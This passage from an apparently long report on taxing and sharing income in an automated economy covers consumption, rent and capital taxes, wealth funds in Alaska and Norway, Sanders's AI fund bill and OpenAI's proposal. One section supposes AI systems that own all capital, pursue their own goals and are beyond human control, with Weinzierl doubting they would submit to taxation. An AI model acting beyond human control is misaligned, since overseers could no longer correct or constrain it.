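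Kulveit finds this unconvincing. A virus kills people, so it is a weak threat against a government that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the government would have a reason to keep the population small or tightly controlled. This is a strong objection to relying on violence, but elections depend on officials, soldiers and increasingly AI systems obeying the result, not on voters being able to build weapons. A democracy could therefore survive full automation if elected governments and independent courts kept control of its machines. That control would matter most where a few people could order an automated army to ignore an election.

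## Tax theory for an economy without wages

A government that wanted to share out the income from machines would first have to decide what to tax. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out what could replace taxes on wages. They recommend taxing consumption and the rent from fixed factors, and taxing the normal return on capital only when those two taxes are not enough.

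### How labour-tax revenue disappears

About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, a shorter version for policymakers. A higher tax on wages raises more from each hour of work but also makes people work less, so revenue peaks at some rate. If α is capital's share of income and ε is the percentage by which people work more when take-home pay rises by 1 per cent, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

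(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε = 0.5, this gives:

| Labour share (1 − α) | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

American taxes of all kinds come to about 25 per cent of GDP. Once labour's share fell below about 29 per cent, no tax on wages could raise that much.

Revenue from wage taxes could still rise in dollars, since total wages can grow while labour's share of income shrinks. But a government that relied on those taxes would have very little to redistribute compared with what the owners of machines received.

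### A consumption tax as a tax on existing wealth

Suppose somebody owns shares worth 100,000 dollars, and the government introduces a 25 per cent tax on everything people buy. The shares now pay for only 80,000 dollars' worth of goods, as if the government had taken a fifth of them. If the owner waits ten years and earns 20 per cent a year, the shares grow to 619,000 dollars and pay for 495,000 dollars' worth of goods, again a fifth less than without the tax. The loss is a fifth whenever the owner spends the money, so the tax gives no reason to spend it sooner.

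A tax on income from capital takes a larger share of people's savings the longer they save. A 20 per cent tax lowers a shareholder's return from 20 to 16 per cent a year. After ten years, the shareholder can buy 29 per cent less than without the tax, and after fifty years, 82 per cent less.

Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government could replace such a tax with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. The proof assumes that everyone can borrow freely and that people's earning power doesn't change over time. The consumption tax also has to stay constant, because people who expect it to rise will spend before it does.

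Without wages, the tax can't discourage work either. Imagine ten people, one of whom owns all the machines and spends a million dollars a year. The government taxes consumption and divides the revenue equally among all ten:

| Consumption tax | Goods the owner consumes | Goods each of the others consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 25% | $820,000 | $20,000 |
| 100% | $550,000 | $50,000 |
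| 900% | $190,000 | $90,000 |

As the rate rises without limit, everyone's consumption approaches 100,000 dollars. The owner has no reason to save less, so in theory the economy grows as fast as it would without the tax.

This works because the tax falls on wealth that people have already accumulated. Korinek and Lockwood set aside an open one-off levy on capital because it looks like expropriation, and people would stop saving if they feared another one. A large surprise increase in the consumption tax could cause the same fear.

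### When consumption taxes reach their limits

A 900 per cent tax would give people a strong incentive to smuggle, barter and make things at home. The damage from a tax tends to grow with the square of its rate, so tripling the rate does about nine times the damage. Korinek and Lockwood expect evasion and home production to limit taxation in a post-labour economy, just as people's willingness to work limits it now.

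Different rates for different goods could reduce the damage. For example, a uniform tax raises the cost of using a dishwasher more than it raises the cost of washing up by hand, because the time spent washing up is untaxed. Higher taxes on goods that go with untaxed activities can partly correct this.

Fast growth would make the limit more pressing, because it requires people to reinvest much of what the economy produces, which leaves less consumption to tax. With consumption at two thirds of income, as in the United States, a consumption tax of 37.5 per cent could raise all of today's revenue. The rate would have to be 57 per cent if people reinvested 56 per cent of output, as in Korinek and Suh's growth example, and 250 per cent if they reinvested 90 per cent.

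Once the consumption tax is as high as it can practically go, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on the normal return to capital. The first percentage point does almost no damage to saving but redistributes income straight away, so the best rate is above zero. As the rate rises, the damage grows until a further increase isn't worthwhile.

### Taxing a fixed factor

Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy that produces with machines and a fixed factor such as land. A household starts with machines worth k. Let R be the present value of its future rent from land, T the present value of its payments from the government, and C the present value of the goods it consumes. With a consumption tax t, its lifetime budget is

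(1 + t)C = k + R + T

Dividing by 1 + t gives

C = k/(1 + t) + R/(1 + t) + T/(1 + t)

The household therefore loses a fraction t/(1 + t) of the purchasing power of its machines and its rent. The government could get the same result without a consumption tax by taking that fraction of the machines once and the same fraction of the rent every year. Its payments to households would shrink by that fraction too, because goods would no longer carry the tax.

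A consumption tax of 100 per cent thus matches a 50 per cent tax on rent plus a one-off 50 per cent tax on capital. The two figures differ only because people quote a consumption tax as a percentage of the price before tax. A 100 per cent tax raises the price of a 10-dollar meal to 20 dollars, and half of that goes to the government.

The government taxes the savings people use to build new machines, so it does not tax the machines again. It taxes land rent every year because nobody had to save to create the land.

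If the consumption tax can't go any higher, the government can raise the tax on rent further. Korinek and Lockwood would keep raising it until owning more land was no longer associated with being able to consume more. Land is their classic example, but they also mention radio spectrum, satellite orbits and unique datasets.

In practice, rent is hard to tell from a normal return. The known deposits of a rare metal look fixed, but a heavy tax on them discourages people from searching for more. A company's high profit may also be the reward for a risky investment.

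A cash-flow tax avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent and a company can deduct the whole cost of a 100-dollar machine at once. The government in effect pays 40 dollars of the cost and takes 40 per cent of the earnings, so the company's return on its own 60 dollars doesn't change. A project that earns only a normal return therefore remains worthwhile, and the government's net gain comes from projects that earn more. But the government would have to share losses as fully as gains, which governments find difficult.

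### Why the choice between energy and capital matters

If land or energy resources are the scarce input, a government can tax their rent without reducing the supply. If machines are the scarce input, taxing their normal return leads people to build fewer of them.

A tax on rent can't raise more than the rent, because, as Trammell points out, nobody will want to own land if the tax exceeds what a tenant would pay. Natural resources earn about 5 per cent of income today, so even a 100 per cent tax on their rent would raise only a fifth of what American governments collect. Land in cities would add to this, but much of its value comes from being near other people or businesses.

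The limit looks different after a lot of growth. Suppose output starts at 100,000 dollars a person, and capital then grows 100-fold, as in the earlier fixed-factor example. If the government took all the rent and shared it equally, each person would receive:

| Elasticity between capital and the fixed factor | Output per person | Rent's share of output | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.7 million | 84% | $1.4 million |
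| 1 | $7.9 million | 5% | $400,000 |
| 2 | $9.1 million | 0.5% | $48,000 |

Even the smallest payment could keep people out of poverty if other goods didn't become more expensive. If land became more expensive, an equal share of the rent would still be enough to rent an equal share of the land. But with an elasticity of 2, owners of capital would keep 99.5 per cent of income, so taxing rent would do little to reduce inequality. Before any growth, the payment would be only 5,000 dollars.

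A capital tax can raise far more but slows growth, because growth in an AK economy depends on reinvestment. With the values from Korinek and Suh's example, a 25 per cent tax on capital income after depreciation would cut growth from 18 to 13 per cent a year. After 50 years, output would be less than an eighth of what it would have been without the tax.

That tax would raise 20 per cent of output, four times as much as taking all the rent at today's share. But in the faster-growing economy, people who received only the rent would be getting more after about 32 years than the tax would give them. The comparison is rough because it ignores how a fixed factor gradually lowers the return on machines.

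Taxing rents from a temporary shortage is riskier. Existing power plants would remain if their earnings from today's shortage were taxed, but investors who expected the same tax on new plants might not build them, which would prolong the shortage.

### Why a levy on electricity is not a tax on energy rent

Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports American proposals for an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. Such a tax falls on every kilowatt-hour, whether or not anyone earned rent from it.

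Suppose a solar farm in a sunny desert can produce electricity for 2 cents a kilowatt-hour, including a normal return, and one in a cloudier place can do so for 5 cents. If users need both, the price is 5 cents and the desert farm earns 3 cents of rent. If the government then adds a levy of 1 cent a kilowatt-hour, the cloudier farm can't stay open unless the price rises to 6 cents. At that price, users pay the whole levy and the desert farm still earns 3 cents of rent. If users respond by using less electricity, investors build fewer solar farms.

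If the government instead taxed the rental value of the sites, it could take 2.4 of the desert site's 3 cents, and the price would stay at 5 cents because the cloudy site has no rent to tax.

A levy on output would come out of rent only if every usable site were already full and even the worst site earned more than its costs. Producers couldn't then raise the price without losing customers, so their profits would fall. Even then, the levy would discourage them from installing better panels on the same land, whereas a tax on the site would not.

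A levy on data centres' electricity would also miss most of the income from AI. In Epoch's model of a one-gigawatt site, a levy of 1 cent a kilowatt-hour would raise about 71 million dollars a year, less than 1 per cent of the site's annual cost. There may be other good reasons for such a levy. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists electricity taxes among its options and notes that taxes can make data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities.

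### If AI systems reinvest most of what they produce

A consumption tax raises little revenue when hardly anyone consumes. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which AI systems own all the capital, spend some of their output on their own goals and reinvest the rest. The model also applies if the owners are a few humans who already have everything they want. Everyone else owns nothing and lives on tax revenue, so the government has to decide how much capital to take each year and how much to leave to grow.

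Suppose 100 dollars of capital becomes 120 dollars in a year, after the AI's own spending. If the government takes 4 per cent of the 120 dollars, people receive 4.80 dollars and the capital grows by 15.2 per cent. If it takes 10 per cent, they receive 12 dollars but the capital grows by only 8 per cent. After about 14 years, the lower rate pays people more each year than the higher one.

The best rate depends on how patient people are. Let β be the value of satisfaction next year relative to the same satisfaction now. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the part of lifetime welfare that depends on the tax rate τ is

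ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

The first term is the gain from taking more each year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The sum is largest when τ = 1 − β. With β = 0.96, a common estimate, the rate is 4 per cent.

This tax takes 4 per cent of the whole capital stock, so it is much heavier than a 4 per cent income tax. In the example, the government takes $4.80 of the year's $20 of growth, or 24 per cent. The result also depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If people are half as willing to postpone consumption in return for growth, Korinek and Lockwood calculate a rate of about 11 per cent, which would take more than 60 per cent of the year's growth.

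The model assumes that the AI doesn't save less when the government taxes it, that its own spending does nothing for people, and that it pays the tax. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts the last assumption and asks why AI systems beyond human control would let people tax them. If people did control the AI, Weinzierl thinks output would be so abundant that it would hardly matter if the tax discouraged some investment.

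The result is more useful as advice to people who still have control. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that a nonprofit running AI for humanity's benefit should also spend a fraction 1 − β of its resources on people each year. The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 were 0.02 per cent of its holdings, far below that fraction, though shares in a private company are hard to sell.

### Robots, compute and tokens

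Korinek and Lockwood sort taxes on AI by whether they fall on consumption or on capital:

| Tax | What it falls on | While people consume most output | If AI systems reinvest most output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning robots | Capital | Discourages investment | Useful |
| Owning compute | Capital | Discourages investment | Useful |
| AI tokens sold to households | Consumption | Suitable | Raises little |
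| Robot services sold to households | Consumption | Suitable | Raises little |

They compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the Industrial Revolution. Korinek sits unpaid on an Anthropic advisory council, and Anthropic would pay such a tax, but the argument follows from standard tax theory and applies equally to a tax on tractors.

Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process. Korinek and Lockwood would tax them when a household uses a chatbot but not when a company uses AI to make something else. Otherwise a car's price could include token taxes paid by the parts maker, the assembler and the dealer, and companies would have a reason to avoid AI even where it was the cheapest method.

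Politicians don't always draw this line. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes an American bill that would spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure and care. A co-sponsor quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* says it would tax certain uses of AI, especially when they lead to job cuts, which would target businesses. There can be a case for this while people still have jobs to lose. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), for example, finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider manual jobs, but that reason would not apply in a post-labour economy.

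Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect token taxes to fade for another reason. In their model, software is easy to copy, so it soon uses all the available chips and robots. Hardware then becomes the scarce input, and software's share of income falls towards zero. A real token tax on the full price of tokens would last longer than their model implies, because that price also covers the use of the chips.

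### Progressive taxes on capital and inheritance

Trammell accepts that a flat consumption tax with equal payments causes no inefficiency in a simple AK economy. But the tax doesn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated. In the earlier example, an owner who reinvested 90 per cent of a 20 per cent return became 14 times as rich in 50 years as one who reinvested 60 per cent. A flat consumption tax would reduce what both fortunes could buy by the same fraction, so the ratio would still be 14.

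Trammell and Patel therefore want a capital tax whose rate rises with wealth, mainly to keep economic and political power widely spread. In the example, if the faster saver didn't cut their spending, the government would have to take 30 per cent of their income each year to stop the gap from growing.

A progressive consumption tax would still discourage saving. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing income minus savings at rising rates, which would make the rich pay more. But people whose fortunes grow would face higher rates if they spent later, so they would have a reason to spend sooner.

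Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. They cite research finding that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive. But the tax would raise little if people lived for centuries or put their fortunes into trusts that never passed to an heir.

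Another proposal is a minimum rate of spending, like the one that applies to American foundations. The faster saver spends only 2 per cent of their wealth each year. A minimum of 8 per cent would make them spend the same share of their wealth as the slower saver and stop the gap from growing. In effect it is a 100 per cent tax on saving above a certain level, so it slows growth too. Rich people might get around it by "spending" on things close to investment, such as research.

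Growiec and colleagues also conclude that taxing capital, or spreading its ownership, would reduce inequality most in an economy run by AI. But their framework doesn't model how people decide how much to save, so it can't show how much these policies would slow growth.

### Capital flight

Owners can escape a national capital tax by investing elsewhere. They can leave existing machines where they are and build new ones in another country. Trammell and Patel point out that capital shifts abroad faster when returns are high.

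Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests everything it earns. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new capital in the other. At a return of 5 per cent, the low-tax country takes more than eight years to have twice as much capital as the high-tax country. At 20 per cent it takes just over two years, and at 100 per cent about seven months. If machines wear out or become obsolete quickly, the high-tax country's share of the capital falls even faster.

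Automation also gives investors more places to put their capital. A robot factory doesn't need skilled workers nearby, and might eventually operate at sea or in space. Land can't move, and people care more about where they live than about where their capital is, so taxes on land rent and consumption are harder to escape than taxes on capital.

International agreements could help. In 2010, the United States passed a law threatening foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such threats work because tax havens have small economies. Trammell and Patel worry that a haven for robot factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. A shortage of energy or suitable land would make this less likely, because it would limit where factories could go.

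### Who bears a capital tax

People could still respond to a worldwide tax on capital by saving less. Albrecht argues that savers require a certain return after tax, and if they don't get it, they consume instead. Capital becomes scarcer until its pre-tax return rises enough to offset the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

This effect can be large enough to leave workers worse off even if they receive all the revenue from the tax. In the earlier economy with an elasticity of 2 between capital and labour, investors require a 33 per cent return, including 30 per cent for depreciation. Without the tax, they add capital until there are nine units per worker, and the wage is 1.00. A 25 per cent tax on the return after depreciation reduces capital to seven units per worker and the wage to 0.91. The tax raises 0.078 per worker, which is less than the 0.088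 fall in the wage.

This is a strong argument against relying on capital taxes while wages still matter. It depends on savers insisting on a fixed return, an assumption Albrecht calls a reasonable long-run benchmark. If the rich kept saving at a lower return, they would bear more of the tax.

The argument is weaker in a post-labour economy, where people have hardly any wages to lose. A capital tax there reduces owners' income, and slower growth eventually hurts everyone who lives on transfers. Albrecht notes that governments could still tax consumption or land, so this part of the argument supports Korinek and Lockwood's order of preference.

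Weinzierl defends capital taxes on different grounds. Most countries tax dividends and profits, even though standard theory advises against taxing the normal return. Weinzierl thinks they do so partly because people are more willing to accept an economic system if those who gain most from it pay tax. If AI made a few owners extremely rich, that acceptance could matter more than the investment lost to the tax.

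Weinzierl also disagrees with Korinek and Lockwood about how to spend the money. Their model pays everyone the same amount, but Weinzierl would rather subsidise work, including meaningful work that earns nothing today. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research that found subsidising work worthwhile only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to do it, such as giving structure to their day or making politics more stable. Otherwise people would be better off getting the same money whether or not they worked.

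## Public wealth funds: the record and the proposals for AI

A government could own shares in the companies that own the machines and collect dividends, instead of taxing the income from the machines. A public wealth fund that holds half of a company's shares receives half of every dividend, as much as a 50 per cent tax on dividends would raise. The fund also gains or loses when the share price moves, and it can vote on who runs the company.

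### How a fund works

Most public wealth funds start with a windfall. Texas created the first in the mid-19th century, using money from land sales to pay for schools (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Kuwait and Kiribati followed in the 1950s with income from oil and phosphates, respectively.

A government without a windfall has to borrow, tax or ask for donations to build a wealth fund. The United States runs a deficit, so economists warn that it would have to borrow to buy shares. If it borrowed at 4.5 per cent and the shares returned 7 per cent, it would gain 2.5 per cent of the fund each year. Paying $820 a year to each of 340 million Americans would therefore take about $11 trillion of new debt. If the shares did badly for a decade, taxpayers would have to cover the interest.

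Somebody also has to vote the fund's shares. Professional managers usually vote for whatever they think will raise long-run returns, but a government can give them other aims.

The payout rule sets how much of a fund's money goes to people now and how much is left for people later. If a fund earns 5 per cent a year after inflation and pays out 3 per cent, it grows by about 2 per cent a year. If it pays out 8 per cent, it loses half its value in about 23 years. Korinek and Lockwood address the same trade-off when they calculate that people should take about 4 per cent of AI-owned capital each year.

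### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982, nearly every resident, including children, has received an equal dividend each year. The fund now has over $89 billion, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

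The dividend was too small to live on in every year from 2022 to 2025. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure included a one-off payment for high energy costs.

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether Alaska's dividend makes people stop working. They compared Alaska from 1982 to 2014 with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states that resembled Alaska before the first dividend. The share of people with a job was practically the same in both. The share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher in the real Alaska, a relative increase of about 17 per cent. To see whether chance could explain the part-time difference, they repeated the comparison for other states as if each had introduced a dividend, and seldom found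 a difference as large.

They suggest that some people work less when they receive the dividend, but that spending it creates jobs for others. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers, which fits this explanation. The study has few years of data from before 1982 to match on, and it can't show what a payment of $20,000 would do. Whether a dividend reduces employment would matter less in a post-labour economy.

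Alaska's politics may be more relevant. The state has no income tax and no statewide sales tax, so when oil revenue fell, the dividend had to compete with schools and roads for money. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money for the dividend, cutting each resident's payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that legislators have to approve the dividend each year like any other spending.

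A 2018 law limits annual withdrawals from the Alaska Permanent Fund to about 5 per cent of its average value over five years, but legislators decide how much of that to pay as dividends. Five per cent of the fund's $89 billion is about $6,000 per Alaskan, while each recipient got $1,000 in 2025. The constitution has protected the fund's capital for 50 years but doesn't guarantee a dividend.

### Norway's fund

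Norway founded its oil fund in 1990. Zuckerman values it at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. The government deposits its net income from oil and gas and withdraws money to balance the budget. Under a rule from 2001, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first assumed a return of 4 per cent and lowered the assumption to 3 per cent in 2017.

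Three per cent of $390,000 is about $11,700 per citizen a year. Norway spends the money on public services and pensions instead of sending people cheques. The Fulcrum reports that the fund now contributes more to the budget than oil profits do.

Norway's oil fund invests only abroad. Spending all the oil money at home would push up prices and the currency, which would hurt other Norwegian exporters. Investing abroad also limits the damage to the fund from a slump in Norway or in the price of oil. The fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies, including more than 2 per cent of all European shares, and generally can't hold more than 10 per cent of the votes in any one company. Despite this diversification, it lost 23 per cent in 2008 and 14 per cent in 2022.

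### Why shares in AI companies are different from oil

Both funds began with resource rent. The oil was in the ground before anybody invested, and oil companies couldn't move it to another country. Norway takes 78 per cent of petroleum profits, but companies keep drilling because they can deduct what they invest. The funds buy shares at the market price, so nobody has to give up shares without being paid.

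An AI fund that didn't buy its shares would have to get them from their present owners without paying for them, for instance through a levy. An AI company's value comes partly from economic rent and partly from the normal return on its chips and data centres, so a levy on its shares would take some of both.

Sanders argues that AI is a public resource because the models were trained on humanity's books, art and computer code. This may be a good moral argument for giving the public a share of the income, but the supply of AI isn't fixed like the supply of land, so a levy could lead investors to build fewer data centres.

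### Sanders's bill for a 50 per cent stake

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and equipment, large AI models or advanced robots. Each company would have to issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund held half of all its shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so a shareholder who had owned 10 per cent would then own 5 per cent.

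The fund would receive half of every class of share, so founders couldn't use shares that carry extra votes to keep it from getting half the votes. The bill doesn't cover power companies.

Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Amazon, would have 90 days to separate their AI operations. The bill also bars companies in other industries from holding shares in an AI company, which would apparently force Amazon and Google to give up their stakes in Anthropic.

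Seven commissioners would vote the shares. Their aims would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the directors they chose could pursue these even if doing so reduced profits. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a proposal but would need another shareholder's support to pass one.

The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its average value each year, minus running costs, for direct payments or for services such as health care and housing. Congress would have to approve the money and decide how to use it, so Americans could end up arguing about the payout every year, as Alaskans do.

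The bill also includes a less noticed, continuing tax on new shares. Whenever a company issued shares to raise money, it would have to give the fund the same number for free. Suppose a company sells shares to pay for a 10-billion-dollar data centre. Private investors would put up all the money but own only half of the data centre, so it would have to be worth more than 20 billion dollars for them to gain.

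If the company paid for the data centre out of profits instead, the fund would bear half the cost, because half the profits belonged to it. The data centre would then have to be worth only 10 billion, as under the cash-flow tax described earlier. The bill would therefore do little harm to investment by established companies with large profits, but it would hurt fast-growing ones that rely on new shareholders. It would also discourage investment in start-ups that expected to pass the 200-million-dollar threshold.

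Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought Sanders's bill unlikely to become law under Republicans. It has not become law, and if that is still true when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### How much a fund could pay

Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 per cent payout from the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. At 4 per cent, the fund would pay each of 340 million people about $820 a year. Paying everyone $20,000 a year at that rate would take a fund of about $170 trillion, close to the net worth of all American households.

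A $7 trillion fund could get there by growing. This table shows the yearly payment per person if the fund pays out 4 per cent a year, in today's money and with a constant population:

| Yearly growth after payouts | At the start | After 10 years | After 25 years | Years until $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $820 | $1,100 | $1,700 | 108 |
| 7% | $820 | $1,600 | $4,500 | 47 |
| 16% | $820 | $3,600 | $34,000 | 21 |

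The last row corresponds to the 20 per cent return in the earlier examples of a fully automated economy. So a fund could support people in a post-labour economy even though it would pay very little today. But if people lost their wages before growth took off, they would need other support for many years.

The payments also depend on AI companies keeping a large share of the income. If competition reduced their profits to a normal return while landowners or power companies collected the rent, a fund that owned only AI shares would receive none of that rent. A fund that owned shares in every industry and some land would be safer.

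A more immediate problem is that the fund may receive little cash. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, points out that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest most of their profits. If the shares yielded 0.5 per cent in cash, a $7 trillion fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. To cover a 5 per cent payout from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year, half of it to private shareholders. Even Nvidia's record quarterly profit of $65.3 billion, if sustained for a year, would come to only $261 billion.

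The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but the bill bars any payout that would require a sale. Cameron concludes that a government can use its shares for influence or for income, but not for both in the long run. This is too strong, since a company that is no longer growing quickly can pay large dividends without anyone selling shares. But the two uses do conflict while companies are growing. If the fund sold 4 per cent of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 to 33 per cent in ten years.

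### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund on 6 April 2026, in a document reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth, as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains. Citizens would receive the returns directly, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

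In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5 per cent of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said recent reports contained many inaccuracies, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). In October, Cameron cited a newspaper report that Altman had privately rejected the idea. OpenAI's fund therefore remains a proposal for discussion and holds no shares.

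A 5 per cent stake would pay people almost nothing. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI a valuation of $850 billion, so 5 per cent would be worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 4 per cent of that each year would give each American $5. If all the companies in Sanders's estimate gave 5 per cent, the annual payment would be about $82.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

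Sanders's bill lists Anthropic as a supporter of an AI wealth fund, but the company's own proposals put more weight on other policies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that taxes on relevant companies or capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He also mentions giving everyone a capital account.

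In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic matches policies to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it recommends measures such as training grants and wage insurance. At 10 per cent, it prioritises more generous unemployment benefits. It mentions sovereign wealth funds only for unprecedented unemployment, as one of several ideas that might be needed, and admits that it is less certain what to do in that case.

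If a fund waits for high unemployment before buying shares, they might be much more expensive by then. A share bought for 100 dollars that grew by 16 per cent a year would be worth 441 dollars after ten years, so a fund that started then would pay more than four times as much for it.

### Windfall clauses

Companies could also promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, as O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). In their illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and half of anything above that.

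World output is about $120 trillion a year, so Nvidia would owe about $1.4 billion at its present rate of profit. A company that earned $2.4 trillion a year, or 2 per cent of world output, would owe about $250 billion. That is about $30 for every person in the world.

A company gives up little by making such a promise while huge profits are unlikely, which is the main argument for asking early. The promise is harder to enforce once a lot of money is at stake. A company could also keep its reported profit low by spending its revenue on more computing power. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

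### Trump's remarks on public stakes

President Trump told reporters on 5 June 2026 that the government might take stakes in leading AI developers and make the American public their partners (鲍, *美国版“AI全民红利”？*). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) noted that Anthropic wasn't taking part. Stan pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public such a stake.

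The government has nevertheless bought into many other companies during Trump's second term. Cameron counts as many as 30 such investments. When officials replaced a grant to the chipmaker Intel with a deal for 10 per cent of its shares, they made no provision for paying the public a dividend. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that the stake is now worth five times what the government paid.

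When TIME asked Trump about AI companies in an October interview, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." By early December, the government had not announced a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

### South Korea's citizen dividend

South Korea's proposal would distribute tax revenue rather than company shares. In May 2026, Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, suggested on Facebook that the country pay its people a dividend from the AI boom, which had greatly increased the profits of the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix. AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing* reports that Kim took Norway's fund as a model.

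Korean shares fell by as much as 5 per cent soon afterwards, and the president's office called the proposal Kim's personal view. According to Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?*, it is difficult to link the fall directly to the post. Korea Economic Daily's *Lee Says Kim's AI Dividend Proposal Was About Extra Tax Revenue* reports that President Lee Jae-myung later defended Kim, saying the money would come from unexpectedly high tax receipts and not from taking companies' profits. The government has not announced a scheme to pay the dividend.

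This version avoids the problem of voting shares and needs no new tax. But memory prices rise and fall sharply, so a country that paid out all the extra revenue in good years would have nothing to pay out in bad ones, which Norway's spending rule prevents.

### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money if it delays one of the company's models for safety reasons. Axios raised this conflict of interest when discussing the reported OpenAI stake. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may like the idea of a fund because it would protect them from regulation and competition.

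Norway offers some evidence that even small stakes can have this effect. In November 2025, its parliament suspended the ethical rules that can force the fund to sell a company's shares. The finance minister had warned that the rules might require the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which provide much of its return.

Governments already have a financial interest in the companies they regulate. The US government taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, so a 5 per cent stake would add fairly little to that interest, while a 50 per cent stake would add much more. Sanders's commissioners would have public safety as one of their aims, but Congress would have to cut payments to voters if safety measures reduced the value of the shares.

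David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, fears the opposite problem, that a government that owned AI companies could use them to watch its citizens. The bill tries to limit political control. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, the president could dismiss them only for failings such as neglect of duty, and they would have to publish their votes. But the leaders of the Senate and the House would draw up all the lists of candidates, so a party that held both chambers and the presidency would have great influence over who served.

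Wilkins and Tucker reply that the alternative is to let a handful of companies reshape work and public debate without any public say. They note that European governments own parts of companies such as Volkswagen and Renault without running the whole economy. Amodei doubts that governments or companies alone can safely control powerful AI, and wants checks on both. A public fund with half the votes in every leading AI company would put much of those companies' power in one place, but without votes it would leave their power unchanged.

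The technology scholars Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier would rather governments regulated AI companies as they do airlines and drug makers. They also favour AI models built by public institutions, such as Apertus, which is less capable than the leading commercial models but much more transparent (*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Public models could give people access to AI without giving the government an interest in a company's profits, but they wouldn't provide an income.

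### When share prices fall

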